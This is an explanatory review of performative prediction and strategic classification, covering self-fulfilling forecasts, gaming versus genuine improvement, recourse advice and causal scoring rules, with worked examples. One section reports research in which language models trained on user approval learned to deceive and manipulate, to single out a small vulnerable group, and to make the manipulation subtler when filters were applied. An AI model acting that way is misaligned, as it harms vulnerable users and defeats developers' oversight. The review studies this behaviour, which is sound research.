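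Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and depends on the published forecast ŷ through a function R. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If R is continuous, its graph runs from the left side of a square to the right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where R(ŷ) = ŷ, and at least one forecast would come true if published. The graph may cross the diagonal several times, and this argument doesn't show which crossing is best for the people concerned.

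Suppose ten households face a flood that would cost each of them 4. They can prevent it if at least six households each spend 1 on a barrier. The local council publishes a prediction of who will contribute, and everyone believes it.

- If the council predicts that nobody will contribute, no household can prevent the flood alone, so nobody does. The prediction is correct, and the households lose 40 between them.
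- If it names six households, each of those six can see that the barrier depends on its contribution, so it pays. The other four have no reason to. The prediction is again correct, and the total cost is only 6.
- If it predicts that all ten will contribute, each household expects the others to manage without it. Nobody pays, the flood comes and the prediction is wrong.

A council that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the correct prediction that saves the households 34. If it trains a model on past years when nobody built a barrier, the model will probably predict that nobody will build one, and the flood will seem to confirm that prediction.

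Góis and colleagues study a more complex game of this kind in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024). People must cooperate to avoid a shared loss, and they decide whether to trust a forecast based on how accurate earlier ones were. A modeller who searches for stable, accurate predictions is likely to leave people with the lowest possible welfare. A modeller who knows how people's trust changes can find better trade-offs between accuracy and welfare, but can't simply publish the most helpful forecast, because people stop listening to forecasts that keep turning out wrong.

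### Language models that learn from users' approval

Developers can train chatbots on feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. A chatbot can earn more approval by giving better answers or by influencing the users who judge them, and developers can't tell which it did from the feedback alone.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win users' approval. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Simulated users supplied the feedback in settings that imitated practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception.

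Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models still learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

A simple calculation shows why training would favour manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose that everyone approves of an honest answer 70% of the time. Vulnerable users approve of a manipulative answer 95% of the time, but other users only 20% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that manipulates everyone gets 21.5% approval, one that is always honest gets 70%, and one that manipulates only the vulnerable gets 70.5%. The gain over honesty is so small that a developer might not notice it. Someone who checked 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

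This is an example of the personalised power that Hardt and colleagues describe. A chatbot that had to answer everyone the same way would lose more approval than it gained by manipulating people, but one that can adapt to each user doesn't face that trade-off.

The users were simulated and the researchers set the 2% themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists. Real users might also notice the manipulation later and withdraw their approval, but that would discourage manipulation only if it affected the reward.

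Williams and Carroll also tried to reduce the manipulation by continuing the models' safety training and by having other language models filter out harmful answers during training. These remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. A filter removes only the manipulation it can recognise, so training on the remaining answers can still reward a model for manipulating people in ways the filter misses.

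## When responding to a model makes people better qualified

If people can change the outcome that a model predicts, a decision rule can improve that outcome as well as sort people. It can lead a student to learn more or a borrower to pay off debts, if that is the most worthwhile way to get a better decision. But the same rule may also reward copying homework or paying to join a stranger's credit card account, so the modeller has to make the useful effort more attractive than the shortcut.

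### Making useful effort worthwhile

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The modeller can't see the effort, only the features it produces. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts of effort spent on each action, feature i has the value

F_i = f_i(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …).

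Here α₁ᵢ is how much a unit of the first action contributes to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The modeller chooses a rule that turns features into a score, and the person divides her effort to get the highest score she can.

Suppose a student can spend each hour either studying or copying homework answers. An hour of copying adds 3 points to her homework mark, while an hour of studying adds 2. If only homework counts, she copies. The teacher then adds a test. An hour of studying also adds 2 points to her test mark, and copying adds none. If the test makes up a share w of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 points to her grade, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). She studies if w is above one third.

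Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example also allows cheating on the test, which adds 3 points an hour to the test mark. Too much weight on the test leads the student to cheat. Any w between one third and two thirds still makes studying her best choice, because studying raises both marks at once, even though it is the slower way to raise either one.

If the shortcuts are easy enough, no weighting works. Suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can match an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, and has 0.2 hours left to raise her marks further. The teacher can get her to study only if

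(points from studying ÷ points from cheating) + (points from studying ÷ points from copying) ≥ 1.

The original numbers give 2/3 + 2/3, which passes. The easier shortcuts give 2/5 + 2/5, which fails.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version. Their test compares one unit of effort on the useful action with the least effort, on any mix of actions, that would raise every feature at least as much. If that least effort is below one unit, nobody will choose the useful action under any rule that rewards higher feature values. If it is exactly one unit, some weighted sum of the features makes the useful action a best choice, so the modeller never needs a more complicated rule. Diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

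The theorem covers one person whose abilities the modeller knows. In a class of students with different abilities, there may be no weights that get everyone to study. A student who earns 5 points an hour by copying and 2.5 by cheating will study only if w is between 0.6 and 0.8. A student with those rates reversed will study only if w is between 0.2 and 0.4, so no single w works for both. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to accept-or-reject rules and to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their features affect one another.

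Some responses to a model are harmful without being gaming in the usual sense. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare risk score that counts a family's use of public services. Parents who fear a high score may give up food stamps or public housing they need.

### What the modeller has to know about causes

The teacher could choose good weights because she knew how each action affected each mark. Miller and colleagues prove that a modeller can't reliably bring about improvement without this kind of causal knowledge.

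They imagine a procedure that takes data on features and outcomes, along with the cost of every change, and either finds a rule that improves the average outcome or reports that none exists. Such a procedure could also discover causes. Suppose the software company knows that open-source contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. It can run the procedure for an imaginary population who can change only their contributions, looking for a rule that would raise their skill. If the procedure finds one, contributing causes skill; otherwise, skill causes contributing. Repeating this for each link reveals the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram.

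The proof assumes that the company already knows which variables are linked and that no unmeasured factor affects several of them. It also assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average. This can fail if, for example, the cause makes the effect more variable without changing its average.

Miller and colleagues say that these are "not hardness results per se". Past data alone often can't show which of two things causes the other, but an experiment can. The company could pay randomly chosen junior engineers to contribute to open-source projects and later compare their skill with that of the junior engineers it didn't choose. Without an experiment, it needs reliable knowledge from another source about whether contributing improves skill.

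A modeller who uses only causal features still needs to know how people will respond, and a model can sometimes make people better qualified without being restricted to those features. Suppose an employer scores applicants only on a coding test. Practice improves skill and skill improves test results, but a higher result doesn't itself make anyone more skilled. In one version of Miller and colleagues' example, practising makes the result easier to raise, so applicants practise half a unit more and their skill rises by half a unit. If practising instead makes the result harder to raise, perhaps because it takes time from memorising answers, the same scoring rule leads applicants to practise less and their skill falls by half a unit.

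The modeller therefore has to predict both how features respond to the rule and how outcomes respond to the features, as *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out. Milli and colleagues assume costs that rise with a person's likelihood of being qualified, and Miller and colleagues add that constructing even these costs from data requires causal knowledge.

### Choosing a score for improvement

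*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the modeller knows how features determine quality but can see only some of them. A car insurer might see how sharply drivers brake but not how often they look at their phones. If quality is a weighted sum of features and the insurer uses a graded score, the score that improves drivers most gives each visible feature its true weight and ignores the hidden ones. This score doesn't depend on how drivers' features are distributed.

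A score trained to predict accidents would usually have different weights. If drivers who brake gently also tend to ignore their phones, gentle braking will get extra weight because it stands in for that unmeasured habit. But a driver who learns to brake gently won't necessarily start ignoring her phone.

The effect of a cut-off depends on how people are distributed, because only those close enough to reach it respond. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, quality depends equally on three features, and the modeller sees only the second and third. Everybody starts at 0 on the first two, and values of the third are spread evenly, say from −10 to 10. Suppose nobody will move by more than 1. A cut-off on the sum of the visible features gives at most about 7% of people a reason to change. If the modeller ignores the third feature and instead requires a value of 1 on the second, everybody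 responds, and average quality rises at least 20 times as much as with the first cut-off.

Everybody also passes under the rule that improves people most, so the modeller can't use it to tell who is better qualified. That may suit an insurer who wants safer roads, but not a college with limited places.

Adding targets can also reduce how much people improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies people who aim for the nearest target within their reach. Someone able to gain 10 points will gain 9 if the only target is 9 points away. If the modeller adds a target 3 points away, that person will gain only 3.

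### When people choose between gaming and improvement

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model a population in which everyone chooses between gaming, improving and doing nothing. Gaming takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise a person's score more and always makes her qualified. Nobody knows exactly how much her score will rise.

This example uses simplified figures from their credit-score simulations. On a scale of 0 to 100, gaming adds 7 to 45 points and improvement adds 45 to 85, with every amount in each range equally likely. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility, gaming subtracts 0.2 and improvement subtracts 0.3.

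Anyone up to 45 points below the cut-off is sure to be accepted if she improves, for a net gain of 0.7. Gaming is better only if its chance of success is above 90%, which is true for people less than about 11 points below. These people game, those between 11 and 73 points below improve, and those further away do nothing. Moving the cut-off therefore changes what people do as well as who is accepted.

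| Applicant | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, scores 45 | Games | Improves |
| Unqualified, scores 30 | Improves | Improves |
| Qualified, scores 55 | Gets in without changing | Games |

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a firm that anticipates gaming and improvement sets a higher cut-off than one that ignores them, under several conditions on how scores overlap and how far each action raises them. Fewer unqualified people then get in by gaming, and more people improve. But more qualified people have to game to get in, which is a form of the burden that Milli and colleagues measure. If improvement is so hard that everyone who responds prefers to game, the higher cut-off still keeps out some unqualified people who would have gamed their way in, but it makes nobody better qualified.

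The pattern does not always hold. In the simulations, the anticipating firm set a lower cut-off than the other firm when most people in a group were unqualified. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also found that when a firm ignored people's responses but had to satisfy a fairness constraint, it lowered the cut-off for Black applicants, which led some of them to game the model instead of improving.

The assumption that improvement always works is optimistic. In the simulations, credit-builder loans are among the improvements that add 45 to 85 points. But Burke and colleagues found in a randomised study that these loans had no average effect on credit scores and hurt people who already had debts.

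### Why improvement can favour stricter rules

Naggita gives another reason to be strict when the modeller is unsure of the true standard. Suppose a score of 70 makes someone qualified, but the modeller knows only that the standard is between 66 and 74. If the cut-off is 66, someone who starts at 60 may improve to 66 and stop, and the modeller will accept her although she is still unqualified. A cut-off of 74 ensures that everyone accepted is qualified. The only qualified people it could reject are those who start between 70 and 74, and if they can all improve to 74, the modeller makes no mistakes.

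A wrongly rejected person can correct the mistake by improving, but a cut-off that is too low encourages others to stop improving before they meet the true standard. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), which Naggita co-wrote, tested this idea by simulating improvement on three real datasets and a synthetic one. Models that were cautious about accepting people sometimes made more errors at first, but their errors fell quickly as rejected people improved.

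The perfect record is somewhat misleading, because people who start between 70 and 74 have to work for an acceptance they already deserved. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) acknowledges that its definition of error leaves out this effort. The argument also requires people to actually improve, since an unqualified person who can fake a score of 74 will get in.

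*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone who changes her features takes on the success rate of people who already had those features. It doesn't divide responses into gaming and improvement. In the loan example, an applicant who climbs from 0.4 to 0.5 then really has a 50% chance of repaying. The table gives the lender's accuracy under three assumptions about applicants.

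| Cut-off | Nobody reacts | Climbing is gaming | Climbing is improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (τ0) | 75% | 68.75% | 71.9% |
| 0.75 (τ*) | 68.75% | 75% | 78.1% |

Shrivastava and colleagues prove that if raising their score makes people better qualified, the rule designed for people who game it is always at least as accurate as the rule designed for people who never react. In the loan example, with a cut-off of 0.5, applicants who start between 0.25 and 0.5 climb to 0.5, and half of them default. With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender rejects these applicants and is wrong about fewer than half of them. Applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.75 climb to 0.75, so more of them repay than under the lower cut-off.

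Under either rule in this example, a quarter of applicants raise their chance of repaying by 0.125 on average, so the higher cut-off doesn't produce more improvement. It moves the improvement from applicants who would probably have defaulted to applicants who would probably have repaid anyway.

Shrivastava and colleagues also state that, with one feature, the most accurate cut-off for improving people lies between τ0 and τ*. The lower limit holds, but the upper one needs further conditions. If nearly every applicant started at 0.6, a cut-off of 0.8 would lead them to climb to 0.8, and the lender would judge 80% of them correctly. With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender would judge only 75% correctly. Improvement can therefore justify an even stricter cut-off than gaming does.

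In simulations with American income data, an ordinary classifier led 4,091 people to change their features, and 1,330 of them went from unqualified to qualified. A classifier trained to expect improvement led only 2,640 to change, but 2,310 of them became qualified. The classifier trained to resist gaming led 725 to become qualified. It was more accurate than the ordinary one on four of the five datasets, but on law-school data its error rate was 30%, compared with 5% for the ordinary one. The theorem compares the best possible rules, which training doesn't always find.

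These improvements depend on the assumption that past correlations show what happens when people change. Under that assumption, the bank in the opening example would treat every extra credit line as an improvement. A modeller who adopts the assumption without testing it skips the causal question that Miller and colleagues say is unavoidable.

### How advice can raise the error rate

A lender could try to encourage improvement by telling rejected applicants what to change, which is called recourse. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves that this can lead to more mistakes, even if everyone who follows the advice improves as much as their new features suggest.

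Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who has a 10% chance of repaying, so its decision has a 10% chance of being wrong. She follows the lender's advice and reaches the boundary between rejection and acceptance, where she has a 50% chance of repaying. She is now much more creditworthy and the lender accepts her, but its decision has a 50% chance of being wrong.

The theorem has four main conditions:

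- The rule is the most accurate one possible for people who get no advice, and every mistake counts equally.
- People exactly on the boundary are as likely to be qualified as not.
- The advice is the cheapest change that would get the person accepted, and going further always costs more, so it takes her only to the boundary.
- Anyone who acts on the advice follows it exactly.

The theorem holds however many people follow the advice, as long as some do. It covers the "compliant" case, in which people take on the success rate that goes with their new features, and the "defiant" case, in which their chances of success don't change. In one example with two groups that have bell-shaped distributions, the error rate rises from roughly 10% to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant one.

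A higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are worse off, although Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever it raises that rate. Suppose nobody in the loan example reacts until the lender explains how to reach its cut-off of 0.5. If the advice brings genuine improvement, the error rate rises from 25% to 28.1%, while applicants' average chance of repaying rises from 50% to 53.1%. A quarter of all applicants get loans they would not otherwise have had, and half of these borrowers default. Whether the advice does more good than harm depends on how much a loan helps those who repay and how badly a default hurts the others. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might change if users and the modeller valued outcomes differently.

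Error still rises if the classifier's boundary is slightly wrong, as long as the people who take the advice were sufficiently likely to be unqualified beforehand. With a bad classifier, error can fall instead. In one simulation, a straight-line boundary fit circular data so poorly that recourse reduced the error rate from 52% to 36%.

Fokkema and colleagues also ran tests on census and credit data, using a separate model to simulate what would happen to people who followed the advice. On the census data, error usually rose, for instance from 16% to 27% for a small neural network. But with one method of giving advice, it fell from 15% to 5% for a classifier built from many decision trees. These tests don't show how real applicants respond to advice.

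A lender who knows it will have to give advice can change its rule in advance. In the loan example, it would raise the cut-off to 0.75. If applicants only game the rule, the lender accepts the same people as it would without giving advice, with the same 25% error rate, and the advice only adds to applicants' burden. If they improve, it still accepts the same people, but more of them repay and the error rate falls to 21.9%. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.75 bear the burden of that gain, because they have to improve before they get a loan.

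Advice that aimed beyond the boundary could avoid the rise in errors without raising the cut-off for everyone, but Fokkema and colleagues note that common methods don't check how likely people are to be qualified after following the advice. Naggita recommends concrete actions instead of changes to individual features, and found in experiments that this led to larger improvements. Applicants must still be able to reach the further goal. Rejected applicants in the loan example all start below 0.5 and can climb by at most 0.25, so advice to reach a 90% chance of repaying would be useless to them. And an applicant who knows that 0.5 is enough has no reason, within the model, to go any further.

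## When the modeller and the population both gain

Izzo and colleagues suggested that a modeller's influence over people could produce data that suit both sides, but they gave no example. Other researchers describe several situations in which this might happen, though they measure gain differently and against different baselines.

### When people want accurate predictions

A loan applicant who will default still wants the lender to predict that she will repay. Someone who uses a shopping site has less reason to mislead it, because a wrong prediction about her taste only gets her bad recommendations. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) studies cases like the shopping site, where people change their features to help the model classify them correctly.

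A task is incentive-aligned if some model makes no more mistakes after people respond to it than the best available model would make if nobody responded. This definition covers the accuracy of predictions but not the effort people put into improving them.

In the simplest version, each person has her own guess about the correct prediction, which is wrong with probability ε. She changes her features if this makes the model agree with her guess and costs no more than a correct prediction is worth to her. The model therefore ends up agreeing with everyone who can afford to change its prediction, and it is wrong about a share ε of them. Its predictions about everyone else stay the same. Its error rate is then

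P(can't afford to change the prediction, and the model is wrong) + ε × P(can afford to change it).

The task is incentive-aligned if some model brings this figure down to the lowest error rate possible without any response, or below it.

Suppose the best model makes 200 mistakes among 1,000 shoppers when nobody responds to it. Of these shoppers, 600 can change the model's prediction about them, and the model is wrong about 180 of those 600. Shoppers guess their own taste correctly 90% of the time. Once they respond, 162 of the 180 correct the model's mistake, while 42 of the other 420 turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the model now makes 80 mistakes.

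Better predictions don't guarantee that the shoppers gain overall. In this example, 204 of them change something, and the number of correct predictions rises by 120. If the burden of each change is more than about 59% of the benefit of a correct prediction, the shoppers lose overall.

Shoppers might also do better to ignore the model and trust their own guesses. Levanon and Rosenfeld show that the model is the better guide if its error rate among people who can't change its predictions is no higher than ε, the error rate of the shoppers' own guesses. In the example, these rates are 5% and 10%.

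They tested a richer version on a dataset in which 290 people rated coats. Simulated users adjusted their profiles so that the model's predictions would agree with their past ratings. A model trained to expect these adjustments was up to 6.4% more accurate than one trained in the standard way, and 12 past ratings per user gave most of the gain. When users chose their adjustments by a different method from the one the model assumed, the gain levelled off at 3.8%. Real people supplied only the ratings, and the experiment didn't measure how much effort it would take to adjust a profile.

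Shared goals of this kind are common in search and recommendation, where the prediction serves the person it is about. In lending and hiring, people usually want a positive decision whether or not it is correct.

### When a wrongful acceptance does harm

Applicants may have more reason to want accurate decisions if a mistake in their favour hurts them later. For instance, a borrower who defaults on a loan can lose her home. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies whether this is enough for both the modeller and the applicants to gain.

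They assume that some features, such as income, have a causal effect on repayment. Other features, such as education in their example, help to predict repayment without affecting it, only because both depend on something the lender can't observe, such as social background.

One of their numerical examples matches this description. Income is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Half of the applicants have a favourable background and repay if their income is at least −0.5. The others repay only if their income is at least 0. A loan is worth 0.5 to every applicant, and raising income by any amount costs that same amount.

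A lender that ignores how applicants react to its rule uses education as a clue to background. Its most accurate linear rule requires an income of about −0.14 from an applicant with the average education for an unfavourable background. If her income starts at −0.4, she will raise it to −0.14 and get the loan. She then defaults, because she needed an income of 0 to repay. She is a false positive, an unqualified applicant whom the lender accepts.

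A lender who anticipates reactions does best to ignore education and require an income of at least 0 from everyone. The same applicant now raises her income to 0 and repays, so the stricter rule turns a false positive into a true positive. People with a favourable background can repay on less, but the lender doesn't lose any of those who could already have repaid, because anyone with an income between −0.5 and 0 can raise it to the cut-off.

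Under this rule the lender makes no mistakes. Góis and colleagues prove that a rule based only on causal features can achieve this whenever background matters only within a limited range of those features and applicants can make the effort needed to move beyond that range. The rule keeps working if applicants later become more motivated, because any extra effort also goes into causal features. In simulations, rules that also used the non-causal feature made more mistakes when applicants tried harder than the modeller had expected.

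A lender who cares only about accuracy will choose the causal rule if applicants can make enough effort. In the example, applicants will spend no more on raising their income than a loan is worth. The causal rule is the most accurate linear rule when a loan is worth at least a third of a unit. If loans are worth less, the lender may do better to use education as well. The lender also has to know which features are causal, which Miller and colleagues showed is difficult in itself.

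If chance affects repayment at every level of income, no rule can avoid all mistakes. Góis and colleagues show that, in this case, a model trained on past data with only causal features loses some useful information, but there is a limit to how badly it can perform once people react. They find no such limit for a model that also uses non-causal features.

### Why applicants lose in the short term

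The anticipating lender has a perfect record, but its rule makes applicants worse off. The table compares this rule with that of a lender who ignores applicants' reactions, using figures from the same example.

| | Lender ignores reactions | Lender anticipates them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 87.25% | 75% |
| Applicants who get a loan and default | 16.16% | 0% |
| Average effort | about 0.055 | 0.0625 |
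| Average utility if defaulting does no harm | about 0.381 | 0.3125 |

If defaulting did borrowers no harm, the anticipating lender would leave applicants about 18% worse off. Góis and colleagues prove that applicants always lose in this short-term sense if the lender cares only about avoiding mistakes and can choose almost any rule, and if there are applicants at every point from which someone could reach either lender's boundary. Under these assumptions, anticipating reactions leads the lender to a stricter rule. Everyone who would have been refused before is still refused, some who would have been approved no longer are, and others have to do more to qualify.

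Some of the people who lose out don't appear as mistakes in the lender's records. Take an applicant with a favourable background, an average education for that background and an income of −0.7. Under the more lenient rule, she would have raised her income to about −0.36, received the loan and repaid it. Under the stricter rule, she would need to reach 0, which she can't do, so she stays at −0.7. She would default at that income, so the lender counts her as a correct rejection.

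### How much harm is enough?

Let δ be the value of acceptance to a person and δ2 her loss from a wrongful acceptance. When the lender switches to the stricter rule, everyone affected falls into one of four groups. For each person, Δc is the change in what she spends on her features, which is negative if she stops trying.

| What happens to the applicant | Change in her utility |
|---|---|
| She stays accepted with the same outcome | −Δc |
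| She would have defaulted but now improves and repays | δ2 − Δc |
| She would have repaid but now gets no loan | −δ − Δc |
| She would have defaulted but now gets no loan | δ2 − δ − Δc |

Write TP for a true positive, FP for a false positive, TN for a true negative (a correct rejection) and N for any rejection. Let P(impr) be the share of people who go from false positive to true positive by improving, and let c(all) be the average of Δc over the whole population. Multiplying each change by the share of people it applies to gives the population's average gain:

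δ2[P(impr) + P(FP→TN)] − δ[P(TP→N) + P(FP→TN)] − c(all).

This is positive when

δ2 > [c(all) + δ(P(TP→N) + P(FP→TN))] / [P(impr) + P(FP→TN)].

The numerator adds the population's extra effort to the value of every acceptance it loses, whether or not the person would have repaid. The denominator is the share of people who are no longer wrongly accepted, either because they improve or because the lender now refuses them.

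Suppose that δ = 1, average effort rises by 0.05, 5% of people lose a loan they would have repaid, 10% lose one on which they would have defaulted, and 15% improve. The threshold is then (0.05 + 0.15)/0.25 = 0.8, so the population gains on average if defaulting costs a borrower 0.9.

| Source of gain or loss | Share of people | Change for each | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve and repay | 15% | +0.9 | +0.135 |
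| Avoid a default but get no loan | 10% | −0.1 | −0.010 |
| Lose a loan they would have repaid | 5% | −1 | −0.050 |
| Extra effort | everyone | 0.05 on average | −0.050 |
| Total | | | +0.025 |

Before we count effort, only the people who improve can gain. Those who lose a loan they would have repaid are worse off by its full value, less any effort they save, and a larger δ2 does not help them. So the condition supports a claim about the average person, not about everyone.

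In the example, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 2 if nobody improved and the other figures stayed the same. In general, if effort doesn't fall, a stricter rule that excludes people without leading anyone to improve can help people on average only if a wrongful acceptance does at least as much harm as acceptance does good. Improvement can bring the threshold below δ because people who improve keep the benefit of acceptance and avoid the harm.

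This happens in the example with income and education, where the threshold is about 0.43 and a loan is worth 0.5. At a loss of 0.45, a defaulter is still slightly better off with the loan, before counting effort. Even so, applicants gain on average from the stricter rule.

These gains are easier to obtain because the model assumes that people consider only δ when they decide how to respond, and ignore δ2. Someone who foresaw a harmful default might turn down the loan or raise her income further without any pressure from the lender. A stricter rule would then prevent less harm. The case for such a rule is strongest where people underestimate the risk or can't tell whether they will be able to repay.

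A real lender may also prefer accepting a good borrower to rejecting a bad one, since only the loan earns money. When Góis and colleagues simulate this preference, a lender that ignores applicants' reactions accepts more people who default, because it can't anticipate that others would improve. A lender that anticipates reactions can get more people to improve instead, which helps applicants if defaulting harms them enough. If the preference is very strong, both lenders choose the same rule.

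Most of the experiments use invented data. For a more realistic test, Góis and colleagues took incomes and ages from a public credit dataset, with age as the non-causal feature. The modeller and the population again both gained when δ2 was high enough. But they generated the hidden background and the repayments, so the test doesn't show that a higher income would have led these borrowers to repay. They also calculated people's responses rather than observing them, and no lender used the rules.

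### When people understand an accurate rule

A modeller might avoid harming anyone by scoring people accurately and making sure that they understand the score. Suppose that each person's score equals her true qualification, h(x), and that she knows exactly how it would change. She will move from x to x* only if the new score is worth the cost:

h(x*) − c(x, x*) ≥ h(x).

Costs are never negative, so h(x*) can't be lower than h(x). Nobody would make a change that lowers her score, and if the rule is accurate, this means nobody would make herself less qualified.

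Bechavod and colleagues prove a version of this for groups when true quality is a weighted sum of features. If everyone can see the whole rule and the modeller uses the true weights, every group's quality improves or stays the same. In their other example, by contrast, a rule designed to maximise total improvement lowered one group's quality.

An accurate rule can still do harm if people see only part of it. Suppose that true quality is the second feature minus 0.2 times the first, and that one group can see only the small negative weight on the first feature. With costs taken from one of the paper's examples, members of this group lower the first feature by 0.1, and the lowest-cost way to do this also lowers the second by 0.05. Their true quality therefore falls by 0.03, even though the modeller's weights are correct. Bechavod and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the cost of changes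 a group understands is separate from the cost of changes it doesn't. The group then has no reason to alter anything whose effect on the score it can't see.

Doing no harm is also a weaker aim than producing as much improvement as possible. In another of their examples, three features have true weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group knows about features 1 and 3, and the other knows about features 2 and 3. The accurate rule raises the two groups' combined quality by 1.11. A rule of the same overall strength that weights all three features equally raises it by 1.15, because it puts more weight on feature 3, which both groups know about. A modeller who wanted the most improvement would therefore choose a less accurate rule.

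### When a truthful score misleads people

Xie and Zhang consider models that are too complicated for people to understand fully. They ask when a single rule is guaranteed to be best for three kinds of welfare at once: the modeller's accuracy, social welfare (improvement and safety), and people's own welfare (whether the model underrates anyone).

People in their model know only how the score behaves near their own position. Someone with information level 1 knows the slope, meaning how much a small change in each feature would affect her score. Someone with level 2 also knows how the slope changes, and so on. People use this information to estimate the rest of the rule, then respond to their estimate.

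The theorem states that all three kinds of welfare are guaranteed to peak together, for any population with any costs, if and only if the modeller can use the true function h as its rule and h is a polynomial whose degree is no higher than people's information level. For example, people at level 1 can work out a straight line from its slope but will misjudge a curve.

In one example, a company is hiring for a junior job and applicants can be overqualified as well as underqualified. The true suitability of an applicant with ability x is

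h(x) = 4x(1 − x),

which peaks at x = 0.5. The company uses this function as its score. Every applicant has an ability of 0.4, so their suitability is 0.96. At that point, the slope is 0.8. Applicants know only the slope, so they expect the score to keep rising at the same rate. Changing ability by d costs d², so they choose the d that maximises 0.8d − d². This gives d = 0.4 and takes them to an ability of 0.8, well past the peak. Their suitability falls to 0.64, although the company's score was truthful throughout.

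Applicants who also knew how the slope changes could work out the whole curve. They would move only to 0.48, and their suitability would rise to 0.998.

The three kinds of welfare need not conflict when the theorem's conditions fail, because the theorem is about a guarantee over all populations and costs. If all applicants in the example started at 0.5, the slope would be zero and they would stay at the peak. If changing ability cost ten times as much, applicants who started at 0.4 would move only to 0.44, and their suitability would rise to 0.986. They would misunderstand the score in the same way, but the higher cost would keep them from overshooting. A modeller who knows the population and its costs may therefore find a rule that works well without meeting the theorem's conditions.

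The other half of the theorem, that the conditions are sufficient, is too strong. To prove it, Xie and Zhang assume that people improve as much as possible when they respond optimally to a truthful rule. But applicants who understand the whole curve stop at 0.48, because reaching 0.5 isn't worth the effort. A quadratic score that peaked at about 0.53 would get them to 0.5, though it would be less accurate. An accurate rule still underrates nobody and, if people understand it, makes nobody less qualified.

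Conflicts can also arise when the modeller can't use the true function. Suppose the company must use a straight line to score five applicants, four with abilities below 0.5 and one above. The line that produces the most improvement overall slopes upwards, so it encourages all five to raise their abilities. This makes the first four more suitable, but the fifth, who is already overqualified, becomes even less suitable.

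### When workers become more skilled but worse off

People can become better qualified without being better off. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) compares an employer who anticipates how workers will respond to a hiring rule with one who only reacts to the existing workforce. The paper starts from Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's 1993 labour-market model.

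In this model, workers can pay to become skilled, and skilled workers tend to score higher on the employer's test. Workers have no other way to raise their scores, so nobody can game the test. A worker trains if

wage × [P(hired if skilled) − P(hired if unskilled)] > cost of training.

Workers have little reason to train when the cut-off is so low that almost everyone passes or so high that almost nobody does. The reactive employer settles on a performatively stable cut-off, and the anticipating employer chooses the performatively optimal one.

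Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on wages, profits and the quality of the test, the anticipating employer earns at least as much as the reactive one and more workers become skilled. The employer's gain is large if wages are high and skilled workers are valuable enough. For example, if skilled workers are 60 percentage points more likely than unskilled ones to pass the test at some cut-off, the anticipating employer earns at least about 60% more.

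For example, take the extreme case where unskilled workers produce just enough to cover their wages, so the employer loses nothing by hiring them. A reactive employer hires everyone, so workers have no reason to train and the employer makes no profit. An anticipating employer could require a test that 80% of skilled workers pass but only 20% of unskilled ones. If the wage is 1 and training costs range evenly from 0 to 1, training raises a worker's expected pay by 0.6, so 60% of workers train.

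| | Reactive employer | Anticipating employer |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who are skilled | 0% | 60% |
| Workers who get a job | 100% | 56% |
| Average wages | 1 | 0.56 |
| Average training costs | 0 | 0.18 |
| Average wages minus training costs | 1 | 0.38 |

The workforce has gained in skills, but its average income after training costs has fallen by 62%. If each skilled worker earns the employer more than about 1.3 after wages, the employer gains more than the workers lose. The employer could then compensate them and still gain overall, but nothing in the model requires it to.

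Somerstep and colleagues find a similar pattern in simulations where skill varies by degrees and every hired worker gets the same wage. The anticipating employer earns more and the workforce contains more qualified people, but workers earn less in total after subtracting their training costs.

Two assumptions help explain this. Workers pay for their own training but earn a flat wage, so the employer keeps whatever extra they produce. The measure of welfare also leaves out what a skill might be worth in another job or later in life. If workers could take their skills to a better-paying employer, training might leave them better off.

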